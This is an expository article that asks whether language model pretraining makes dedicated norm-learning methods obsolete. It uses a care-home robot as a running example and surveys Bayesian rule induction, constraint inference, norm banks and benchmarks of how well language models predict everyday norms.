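# Does language model pretraining make dedicated norm-learning methods obsolete?

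## What norm learning is and what pretraining might replace

Norm learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can learn which behaviour a group of people accepts. Researchers have built methods that learn norms from observed behaviour, large collections of human judgements, and demonstrations by people who already know the norms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mainly to predict text, yet they also predict many everyday norms well. Some of the dedicated methods may therefore no longer be needed, depending on what each was for.

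*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a new care home worker's first day. Nobody has written down where to walk to avoid disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. The worker learns these norms by watching others and noticing who gets scolded. A care robot starting work there would face the same task. To extend the example, suppose that by custom the armchair by the window belongs to one resident, and that the robot's duties include tidying the common room and helping visitors to a seat.

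### Norms, sanctions and habits

A norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which members uphold by how they react. Unlike a locked medicine cupboard, a norm does not physically stop a robot from acting. The robot can help a visitor into the window armchair even if the group considers this unacceptable, and the only sign of the mistake may be that the room falls silent.

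That silence is a sanction, meaning any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off. Sanctions range from a frown to exclusion or a fine, and most are mild. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) counts both imprisonment and gossip as sanctions. It also includes smiles, since approval steers people too, though only disapproval marks a violation.

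Definitions of "norm" differ in how large a group they require. The earlier paper *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for patterns of approval and disapproval that hold among strangers across much of a society. By that definition, a family's expectation that everyone wash their hands on coming home is something smaller, which grows out of the history of the people involved. The same would be true of the armchair. Li and colleagues apply the word to any community with a shared classification backed by sanctions. Their usage is more practical for a machine that has to work in one particular building, because losing her chair will upset the resident whether or not the rule counts as a norm.

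Norms also differ from habits, and a machine that learns by watching can easily confuse them. Nearly everyone in the home may take tea at four, though nobody minds if someone skips it. Most of the staff may glance at their phones during meals, though most of them also think it rude. A robot that only counted how often people do things would treat tea as compulsory and phones at table as fine. Leibo and colleagues make a related distinction in the 2024 paper between norms and conventions, which are patterns that people repeat because of precedent. Nuts and bolts come in matching thread sizes by convention, and this doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. Similarly, a survey question about how appropriate an action is measures something different from one about how often people do it.

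An explicit norm is one that someone has written or stored in a form that a person can read and change, such as a notice in a staff room. An implicit norm guides behaviour without anyone stating it. The two can conflict, as in Leibo and colleagues' example of a road where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but everyone drives at 75, so a driver who obeys the sign gets honked at.

Some implicit norms are harder to write down than others. The snack queue is implicit only because no one has taken the time to write down its rules, which someone could do by interviewing a nurse for an hour. It is harder to specify how close to stand to a person during a conversation. When asked, some people name different distances and others show the distance with their hands, but they agree quite well on who is standing too close. Any method that relies on collecting written rules will therefore do better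 with the queue than with conversational distance.

### How norms get into a language model

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the ones before it. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Training therefore raises the sum of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it. This formula has no term for norms. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) describes the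 models as complex probability calculators for the next token. ("MASs" are multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact.)

Language models can learn norms during pretraining because people talk about them. A sanction often reaches many more people than its target, and Leibo and colleagues base much of their 2024 theory on this fact. Someone who tells friends that the president behaved appallingly won't affect the president, who will never hear of it, but may well change the friends' idea of what a president is allowed to do. People can learn norms this way for situations they have never been in. Much of this talk is written down, in advice columns, complaints about neighbours, apologies, and novels where a dinner party goes quiet after a rude remark. A model can better predict how a story continues after a guest lights a cigarette at the table if its weights reflect how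 dinner guests react to such things.

There is good evidence that this happens on a large scale, at least for the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the combinations were on a scale from 0 to 9. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which nobody had given a list of rules for these combinations, to estimate the average rating. Its estimates were closer to the average than any participant's ratings were. The comparison slightly favours the model, because it had to predict an average while the people gave their own opinions.

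GPT-4.5, however, was a finished product, so its training had gone beyond pretraining. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well and weakens those that score badly. Pretraining includes both cruel and kind text, so a model that has only been pretrained can continue a scene with a brusque orderly as fluently as a scene with a gentle one. Later training shifts the output towards the conduct that the developer wants from an assistant. Strimling and colleagues credit their result to statistical learning from language alone. That may be right, but their test cannot separate the contribution of pretraining from that of later training. Finding out would require running the same test on a model before its later training.

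Neither stage would normally cover the care home's customs. They have probably never appeared in any text, and the developer's idea of a good assistant includes nothing about an armchair. That leaves in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current input without any change to its weights. If the manager types the house rules into the robot's instructions, the model can use them straight away. If nobody does, the input contains at best a record of what people did and how others reacted, and the model has to infer the rule from that.

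### Four jobs

Norm-learning methods can do four different things: supply the content of norms, infer norms that nobody knew beforehand, put norms into a form that people can inspect, and make a machine act on them. Much of the disagreement over whether these methods are obsolete comes from treating the four as one. Savarimuthu and colleagues divide the field similarly, into norm discovery, normative reasoning and conformance. But their "discovery" covers two activities that pretraining affects very differently: drawing out norms that a language model has already absorbed, and learning a new norm, for example from being told off.

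Pretraining has reduced the need for dedicated methods most in supplying the content of norms. Leibo and colleagues (2024) recall a problem from 2016 about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, since a phone probably belongs to someone. Safety researchers found this hard because they expected to have to spell out common sense in a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour. A language model has already learned the difference from text, and Leibo and colleagues conclude that "There is no need to impart that knowledge in a piecemeal way." Likewise, no one needs to build a norm bank, a large collection of norms or judgements that people have written or checked, to get the robot in the common room to bin the wrapper and set aside the hearing aid. It is less clear how far this extends beyond the United States. *Large language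 models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) is a comparison that draws on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies.

Models do worse when they have to infer a norm from what they observe. Li and colleagues placed models in a simulated community with a hidden rule, let them watch and act for 200 steps, and then tested them in new episodes. To succeed in an episode, a model had to finish its task without a single violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of the difficulty lay in discovering the rule. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% without being told. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated debating community, where agents that relied on memory alone consistently failed to learn new norms, even when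 they were built on frontier models.

These figures may be too high or too low for a real care home. Li and colleagues deliberately chose arbitrary rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. A real home's customs are less strange, and general knowledge about old people and favourite chairs would give a robot a head start. On the other hand, the simulation marked every violation immediately with a red cross, and real residents would give less prompt and consistent feedback. Some dedicated methods are designed for this problem, for instance by keeping a list of candidate rules and updating the probability of each as evidence comes in.

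If the robot does stop offering the armchair to visitors, the manager still cannot tell what rule it has inferred. It may have inferred that the chair belongs to one resident or that visitors may not sit by the window, and its behavior would look the same until someone put a second chair by the window. No one can identify the rule by inspecting the model's weights. Savarimuthu and colleagues sketch one remedy with Rosie, an imaginary childcare robot. When a child under three asks for a large pair of scissors, Rosie consults a language model, finds that fetching them would violate two norms, offers safety scissors subject to the mother's consent, and stores the new, more specific norms in its memory. The researchers include this memory to avoid retraining the model for each new norm. If the entries are in ordinary language, the mother could also read them and delete one. Nobody has tested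 whether such entries would govern what the robot does next.

Having a rule does not guarantee that a model will comply with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, when given the norm, still failed in about one episode in eleven, almost always by breaking the norm rather than leaving the task unfinished. A simple planning program with the same rule built in never failed. Results from a simulated household are more encouraging about whether models can follow local instructions that conflict with old habits. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models control of a robot in the home of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, along with explicit house rules. It then reversed some of the rules so that, for example, children were to be served before elders. Of 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones, so the models followed the written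 rules regardless of what pretraining had taught them about elders. The count excludes cases that a model had failed under the original rules, and Kim and colleagues warn that one family's customs do not represent other households or cultures.

The care robot therefore needs no dedicated method for the sweet wrapper but may well need one for the armchair. Even a single piece of research can be partly out of date and still useful. A good language model would learn little about American restaurants from a norm bank, but people can read, argue over and correct the norms listed in it, which they can't do with a model's weights.

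### Three views

Those who think pretraining is enough would tell the robot to behave as a good care assistant does and rely on its pretraining for the rest, much as Leibo and colleagues suggest telling a cleaning robot to act like a human janitor. Others hold that an agent must learn norms from the community it enters, and that the important skill is normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust. A third group would have language models work with explicit norms. The model would supply general knowledge of care homes, and the staff would keep a list of rules that they can read and change.

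## How dedicated norm-learning methods work

Dedicated methods learn from observed behaviour, from demonstrations or from collected judgements. Learning from behaviour rests on arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose that tape marks off part of the common-room floor, and that the care robot sees a nurse walk the long way round it. A norm may forbid crossing, or she may have wanted to look in on someone by the far wall. Say that a person takes the detour with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that the robot initially gives the norm a probability of 0.05. Bayes' rule then gives

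*P*(norm | detour) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.20.

The last 0.95 is the initial probability that no norm exists. Each detour multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, so a second detour raises the probability to about 0.54 and a third to about 0.85. These figures assume that each person decides independently. If two of the three nurses were only following the one in front, three detours would be little more evidence than one.

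Now a visitor walks straight across and nobody reacts. People cross with probability 0.05 if the norm exists and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the odds that it exists fall by a factor of 16, and the probability that it exists drops from 0.85 to about 0.26. The robot would have to see two more detours to be as confident as it was before.

The same crossing becomes evidence for the norm if someone calls out "Not through there!" Suppose a crossing draws a rebuke half the time if the norm exists and 2% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of seeing a crossing followed by a rebuke is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 under the norm and 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 without it, so the probability of the norm rises from 0.85 to 0.90. Silence from people who saw the crossing and could have objected would instead lower the probability to 0.15, compared with 0.26 from the crossing alone.

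Rebukes also help the robot tell whether a patch is forbidden or people avoid it for some other reason, which it can't learn from detours alone, however many it sees. People would walk round a wet patch just as reliably as a forbidden one, but they wouldn't scold anyone for stepping in it. To use the rebuke, the robot has to connect it to the visitor crossing the patch and not, say, to the visitor's muddy shoes.

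### Bayesian rule induction

In practice, a robot isn't given the figures 0.95 and 0.2, and it has more than one possible rule to consider. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that calculate such figures for 68 candidate norms. The agents live in a small simulated world adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. They eat apples, which regrow faster when other apples surround them and more slowly when a nearby river is dirty, so someone has to clean the river. Each agent has its own territory and the appearance of a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

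The researchers define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has not. They write norms as prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition names an action and an outcome that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

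Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated their candidate norms by enumerating combinations of such conditions and thresholds, which produced 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Many differ only in a threshold, such as whether cleaning is required at 30% or 35% dirt. A few are arbitrary, like a ban on moving while facing north. Every candidate starts with a probability of 0.05.

The learner then has to work out how likely an observed action would be if a given norm held. It assumes that the other agents plan ahead, comply with the norms while pursuing their own rewards, and already know the norms for certain. The last assumption is false whenever newcomers watch other newcomers, but without it the learner would also have to estimate what every other agent believes about the norms.

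For each candidate norm ν, the learner runs a planning program as if ν were in force. This yields a value *Q*^ν(*s*, *a*), the total future reward that an agent can expect from taking action *a* in state *s*, after subtracting the cost of any violations. The Boltzmann rule converts these values into probabilities:

π(*a* | *s*, ν) ∝ exp(*Q*^ν(*s*, *a*)).

An agent that chooses in this way usually takes the best action, sometimes a slightly worse one and rarely a much worse one. The figures for the taped floor would follow if crossing were worth 1.4 units more than the detour without the norm and 2.9 units less with it, a penalty of 4.3 for violating the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set the penalty for breaking a prohibition at 1, the same size as the reward for one apple. If later consequences are ignored, that penalty divides the odds of a forbidden action by only about 2.7. Their learner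 therefore gets less evidence from a single observation than the care robot gets from a detour, so it needs more observations.

The learner multiplies each norm's current probability by the probability of the actions it has just seen, rescales, and repeats this at every step. An exact calculation would be infeasible, because any subset of the 68 norms could be in force and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore update each norm's probability separately, as though it were the only norm. As a result, a norm's probability doesn't fall when a similar norm already explains the behaviour. For example, a cleaner who starts work at 30% dirt also complies with a rule to start at 40%, so the same behaviour raises the probability of both rules, and the second stays high even if the first is enough to explain everything the cleaner does.

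Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran their main experiment 13 times, placing one learner in a world with three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps, the learner gave a probability of at least 0.95 to 83% of the norms in force. The researchers compare this with the millions of steps needed by model-free methods, which adjust behavior by trial and error without a model of the world.

The learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. By the end, only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, with about nine false norms alongside four true ones. Longer observation helped it find the true norms but made its list less accurate. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25% of the norms in force, but 47% of those it had accepted were real. When only one norm was in force, 6% of the norms it had accepted by the end were real.

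Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of true ones. Others came from regularities that had nothing to do with norms. For example, the cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. A care robot could similarly infer that nobody may enter the laundry room on Sundays, when people stay out only because there is no laundry to do.

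The learner also made the opposite error. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the duty, and ended with an average confidence of only 0.4 that the duty existed. The taped-floor calculation likewise can't distinguish a visitor who crosses because no norm forbids it from one who trips and stumbles across.

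Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive when agents die and newcomers replace them. Agents passed on a ban on over-picking apples even when each lived for only 50 steps, but they did not reliably pass on obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and the agents in this experiment picked a new random set of norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned a long task halfway. In another experiment, three learners began with no established norms and came to agree on some by tentatively complying with possible norms and watching each other do so. Many of these norms, such as not moving while facing east, had no function.

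None of these experiments included sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists and also gives agents an incentive to comply. They set aside the incentive because designers can often build a machine that complies without it. The machine still needs the evidence, and to use it, it would have to estimate how often violations draw a rebuke, as in the example of the visitor.

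Earlier research on norm identification in multi-agent systems includes a method for identifying prohibitions among software agents, published by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and others in 2013, and a Bayesian approach published by Cranefield and others in 2016, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite for the idea of learning from passive observation. Looking back on this tradition, Savarimuthu and colleagues say that its agents reason with symbols designed for one restricted environment, and that many of them know the norms in advance, which is unrealistic where norms change. Where sanctions appear, the agent usually receives them as a ready-made signal, so it doesn't have to work out whether an ambiguous reaction, such as a sudden silence, is a rebuke.

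### Constraints from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what people want from what they do, by searching for a reward function under which their observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. Usually many functions fit, including one that gives zero reward for everything, since it makes any behaviour optimal. Prohibitions are also awkward to express, because a reward function can only penalise a forbidden action, not rule it out.

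Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the reward is known and infer which prohibitions would explain the behaviour. For instance, the care robot might know that staff want to take a short route to the far door, and infer from their detours where they may not walk.

Their starting point is a model in which a person takes an allowed route ξ with probability

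*P*(ξ) = exp(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*,

where *R*(ξ) is the reward for the route and *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all allowed routes. A forbidden route has a probability of zero. Banning some routes makes *Z* smaller, so all the remaining routes become more probable. The prohibition that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything that a demonstrator did.

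On the taped floor, the robot expects 80% of people to cross if no norm exists. Banning crossings raises the probability of a detour from 0.2 to 1, so three observed detours are 5³, or 125, times as likely under the ban. The Bayesian calculation gives a similar factor, 4.75³ or about 107. If someone then crosses, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.26 and can recover with further detours, but Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards the ban permanently, because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

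The best explanation by this standard would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. To avoid this, the algorithm adds bans one at a time and stops when another ban would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones. Each ban covers a single state, action or feature, and the algorithm always picks the one that rules out the most remaining probability. Choosing bans one by one may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the resulting set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

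They tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly identified constraints on a state, an action and a feature of the grid. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner wouldn't move that way anyway. The Bayesian learner has the same limitation. If no visitor ever wants the window armchair, the robot can't learn whose it is by watching, because the absence of an action is not evidence of a norm when the action would be just as unlikely without one.

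Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward function from walks across the empty floor, then ran the algorithm on the walks with the obstacle. It located the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

The method cannot distinguish complying with a norm from avoiding an obstacle. In Scobee and Sastry's example, it models a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour and an engine too weak to accelerate beyond a certain rate as the same kind of constraint. The care robot would also treat the taped strip and the piano alike. This hardly matters when the robot only has to get across the room, but if a resident falls on the far side of the tape, the robot should treat the tape as something it can cross.

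Researchers still usually assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. They fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one way to do this, using an adjustable penalty on the number of constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from Scobee and Sastry's formulation, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still sets out the same model of how people choose routes.

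Fixing the reward is reasonable for someone walking across an empty laboratory. But a nurse crossing a common room wants several things at once, and may go out of her way to straighten a blanket or avoid a talkative relative. A robot that assumes she only wants the shortest route will wrongly infer prohibitions to explain these detours.

### Norm banks

People write down the norms in a norm bank, so this method requires neither observation nor demonstrations. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started from 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations. Of these, 62,000 came from the titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 30,000 came from a collection of very short stories, and 12,000 came from headlines of the Dear Abby advice column.

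Forbes and colleagues then paid online workers to write one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, as if explaining the basics of good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and make sense without the situation that prompted it. The workers also had to aim for moderately general rules. If the situation was that someone hadn't tipped a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague and "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" was too specific, while a rule that it's usually fine not to tip cashiers in shops was about right.

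The result was 292,000 rules averaging ten words. Workers then labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it and what share of people would probably agree with the rule. They had to record the rule's judgement even if they disagreed with it, but could use the agreement estimate to mark it as controversial. The rules for one situation can support different judgements of it. For "punching a friend who stole from me", they include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge.

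This variety has limits. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which used the collection to study individual Reddit users' judgements, reports that many situations have only a few rules and that in most of these the rules support just one side. Its researchers had to add opposing rules by hand, largely by swapping judgement words for their opposites. Forbes and colleagues had told their workers not to write simple inversions because these add little new information. That guideline makes the list of norms efficient but less useful for finding out what people disagree about.

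Even a bank of this size covers only the situations in it, so Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write rules for new ones. Human judges rated the rules' relevance from 1 to 3. Rules from a pretrained GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, scored 2.53 after the researchers trained it on the bank. Rules from the same design trained on the bank alone scored 1.37, barely better than the 1.25 for rules picked at random. Even in 2020, most of the ability to apply the bank to new situations came from pretraining. The bank was still necessary, because the pretrained model produced nothing resembling a rule of thumb until the researchers had trained it on some.

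Rules in Social Chemistry 101 leave out most of the context. In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted norms that change when a detail of the situation changes. For example, a customer may drink coffee in a café, but a working barista may not. Details can also interact. Drinking a soda is generally acceptable while working, and acceptable for a waiter, but not for a waiter who is working.

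Forbes and colleagues had asked workers to write norms for a given situation. Ziems and colleagues reversed this task, starting from a behaviour and asking for situations. They assembled 129 settings, such as a bus or an amusement park, and prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to list people one might find in each and things one would or would never do there. Filtering left about 113 behaviours per setting. Workers then specified when each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected by combining conditions on people's roles and attributes, their other activities and the surroundings. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, and also from a patient who is still checking in.

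The workers lived in the United States and earned a median of $30 an hour. They had to pass a six-question test and then a trial round, in which the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 submissions. The bank contains 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

Despite this care, when other people checked a sample of the entries, a majority of checkers marked only 55% as fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what people know. One worker recorded that honouring ancestors is normal at Cambodian New Year, and another who didn't know the custom marked it as unexpected. The labels may add to the confusion, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is simply very likely, including habits such as having tea at four.

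GPT-3 could do part of the workers' job. Ziems and colleagues gave a later version of the model seven examples from the bank and asked it for the conditions under which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Judges marked 61% of its answers as correct, compared with 55% of the entries written by people. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because its answers tended to be more conventional and the workers had been encouraged to think of unusual cases.

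Developers mostly use norm banks as training data. Delphi, a system that passes moral judgement on short descriptions of behaviour, learned from such banks. Ziems and colleagues found that training a small language model on NormBank raised its accuracy at choosing between two moral judgements from 64.3% to 71.1%. A model trained this way stores the norms in its weights, so correcting an entry in the bank has no effect on the model until someone retrains it.

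### What the methods need

Learning norms from behaviour requires a list of candidate norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan needed 68 for a world containing little besides apples, a river and some territories. For a common room, a researcher might combine ten objects, ten actions, five roles and six times of day, which gives 3,000 possible rules. If none of them mentions whose chair it is, the robot can never learn the norm about the armchair. It will instead assign a high probability to whichever candidate comes closest, perhaps a ban on visitors sitting by the window. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm takes its candidates from the states, actions and features of its model, but someone has to choose those features. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the candidates' initial probabilities.

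To predict what people would do under each candidate norm, both methods also need a planning program, a model of how actions change the world and a reasonable idea of what people want. All three are available in a grid of apples because the researchers built it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that planning makes their approach slow to run even there, and it has to consider each candidate norm separately.

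The observations also have to be unusually good. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner observes the whole world and everyone's actions, whereas a care robot misses whatever happens behind a door or while it is charging. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs demonstrations with no violations, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future work. Until then, someone who already knows the rule the robot is supposed to learn must first remove the demonstrations that break it.

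Norm banks avoid all of this by paying people to write norms down, but those people can only record what they know. Forbes and colleagues confined their study to the norms of English-speaking North America. Ziems and colleagues drew on people living in the United States in 2022 and have no data on how quickly the entries will go out of date. Nobody would hire a crowd of workers to record the customs of one care home, but its manager could write the entry for the armchair in a minute, using NormBank's format: in the common room, sitting in the window armchair is unexpected if the person is not the resident it belongs to.

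## The case that pretraining is enough

The manager's one-line entry for the armchair would be useless to a machine that hadn't already learned what a visitor is, or that a resident may be upset to find a stranger in her chair. A language model learns such things in pretraining. Someone who thinks pretraining is enough would say that the model learns nearly everything else about how to behave in a care home too, so the staff only have to mention the few customs specific to their home. They would conclude that nobody needs to build a norm bank or a program that infers norms from behaviour.

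Leibo and colleagues' theory of how people behave, set out in their 2024 paper and developed in the 2026 one, gives one reason to take this seriously.

### Behaviour as pattern completion

The theory treats a person as if they had a language model in their brain, already trained on the culture they grew up in. Leibo and colleagues call it a pattern-completion network, *p*. A person notices something, recalls relevant memories, and the network then supplies one thought after another, each depending on everything that came before. The last completion is what the person does. Leaving out some detail about how memories enter the process, each thought *z*ₖ and the final action *a* come from the same operation:

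*z*ₖ ~ *p*(· | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ₋₁), and then *a* ~ *p*(· | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ).

Here *o* is what the person observes, *n* is the number of thoughts, and "~" means that the network picks a continuation according to its probability. A language model chooses its next token in the same way. These formulas involve no maximisation, whereas most economic theories of norms assume that people maximise something, such as reward or utility.

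The network's completion depends on the questions a person implicitly asks. Leibo and colleagues borrow three from the political scientists March and Olsen: "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The answers to the first two become part of the context for the third, and the answer to the third is the action. Leibo and colleagues mean that people behave as though they talked to themselves like this, not that they literally do.

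Their 2026 paper gives a small example. Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she remembers her friend Bob asking her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is also less likely to eat the apple, and this memory will affect her in many other situations that involve apples. If the banana is replaced with a plate, Alice won't eat the plate, because the knowledge that plates are inedible is in the network's weights, not because she remembers a rule against it.

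Leibo and colleagues place norms in the same two locations. Explicit norms, like the ban on apples, affect Alice only when she recalls them and so brings them into context. Implicit norms, like her knowledge of plates, are stored in long-term memory, which corresponds to a model's weights, and guide her without recall. An explicit norm can become implicit if a person follows it often enough, much as fine-tuning moves information from examples into weights.

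This division matters for norm banks because Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms guide most everyday conduct. People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it, even when distracted, whereas applying a rule step by step takes attention. If the theory is right, nobody could put most of what the care robot needs to know into a list of rules, however long. A network trained on enough examples of people behaving well and badly might still learn it.

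The theory also doesn't require a separate mechanism for norm learning. The 2026 paper defines a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more probable. Before the common room falls silent, the robot is more likely to offer a visitor the window armchair than the sofa, and afterwards it is more likely to offer the sofa. The silence changes the robot's choice just by becoming part of its context, as Bob's request did for Alice. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing sanctions in this way. If language models could do the same reliably, a robot would not need a list of candidate norms or a program to update their probabilities.

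Pretrained models can't do this so far. Li and colleagues came close to testing that conjecture in a simulated community, where the best model succeeded in 55.3% of episodes without being told the rule. The models' failures weaken the inference from the theory to what a pretrained model can do today, though they don't refute the theory as an account of people.

Leibo and colleagues do not claim that dedicated methods are obsolete. They come closest in the 2024 paper, where they argue that chatbots often behave inappropriately because they have so little information about their situation, such as who the user is, why the user is talking to them, and whether they are addressing one person or a crowd. They therefore default to the bland manner of a corporate helpline. The remedy would be to supply more details, such as the user's region and social role, the kind of application the chatbot is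 running in, and whether today is a holiday. For current systems, they say, this mostly means adding the information to the prompt rather than changing the model's weights.

But the same paper calls for a good deal of further training, in which a pretrained model learns norms from a community. Leibo and colleagues imagine a provider supplying a general model that communities copy and adapt, so an assistant for comedy writers and one for kindergarten teachers would end up with different standards of what is appropriate. A community could write rules into the prompt or retrain the model on its own examples. The model could also keep learning from the approval and disapproval of the community's members.

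A prompt may also fail to override a norm that a model has already learned. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues argue that people usually follow implicit norms over conflicting explicit ones, because nobody can argue themselves out of a habit. They see the same effect in language models, where changing the weights alters behaviour more dependably than giving an instruction. If they are right, a model might follow a general habit of giving guests the best seat instead of the manager's rule about the armchair. However, models followed Kim and colleagues' reversed house rules in 56 of 57 cases, which suggests that this is a smaller problem for recent models than the theory would predict.

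These arguments make it plausible that a pretrained model could know how to behave, but they don't measure how much it knows. Leibo and colleagues argue for their theory mainly because it is simpler than reward-based theories, which they accept could explain the same facts. But one of their assumptions suggests a test. They suppose that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same pattern-completion network, so a single model trained on enough of that culture's text can stand in for all of them. Such a model should be good at predicting what people in that culture think on average.

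### How well models predict everyday norms

Strimling and colleagues measured this for the United States. They used 555 scenarios, each combining a behaviour with a situation, and each of the 555 participants rated 50 of them. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate each scenario's average rating to two decimal places, and took the mean of its answers.

The estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings across scenarios (*R*² = 0.89). They were off by an average of 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 9. Some of that error comes from the human data. The average ratings had a typical standard error of 0.32, so even someone who knew exactly what all Americans thought would appear to be off by about 0.25.

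OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, and Strimling and colleagues repeated the test that August with three other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76 on average, which was closer to the average ratings than 99.5% of the participants. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.81 and came closer than 99.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was off by 0.87 and came closer than 98.0%. The figure for GPT-4.5 had been 100%. The participants could only answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' answers. GPT-4.5 then came closer than 553 of the 555 participants, and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, came closer than 96%.

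These percentages make the models look better than they are, because participants gave their own views while the models estimated the average. Suppose ten people rate how appropriate it is to use a phone at a family dinner, and five answer 3 and five answer 7. The average is 5, so each person is off by 2 despite reporting their own view perfectly. A model that answers 5 has no error, even if it has no information about dinners that the ten people lack.

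Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than an estimate of a shared standard. This seems partly right, since someone who rates laughing at a job interview probably thinks about how interviewers would react, not whether they enjoy laughing. But a participant who knows that opinion is divided still has to give their own view, whereas the model can choose a rating in between. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average too, as Strimling and colleagues suggest for future research. Until then, the *R*² of 0.89 is better evidence than the model's outperforming 555 people, because it doesn't depend on how well the participants did.

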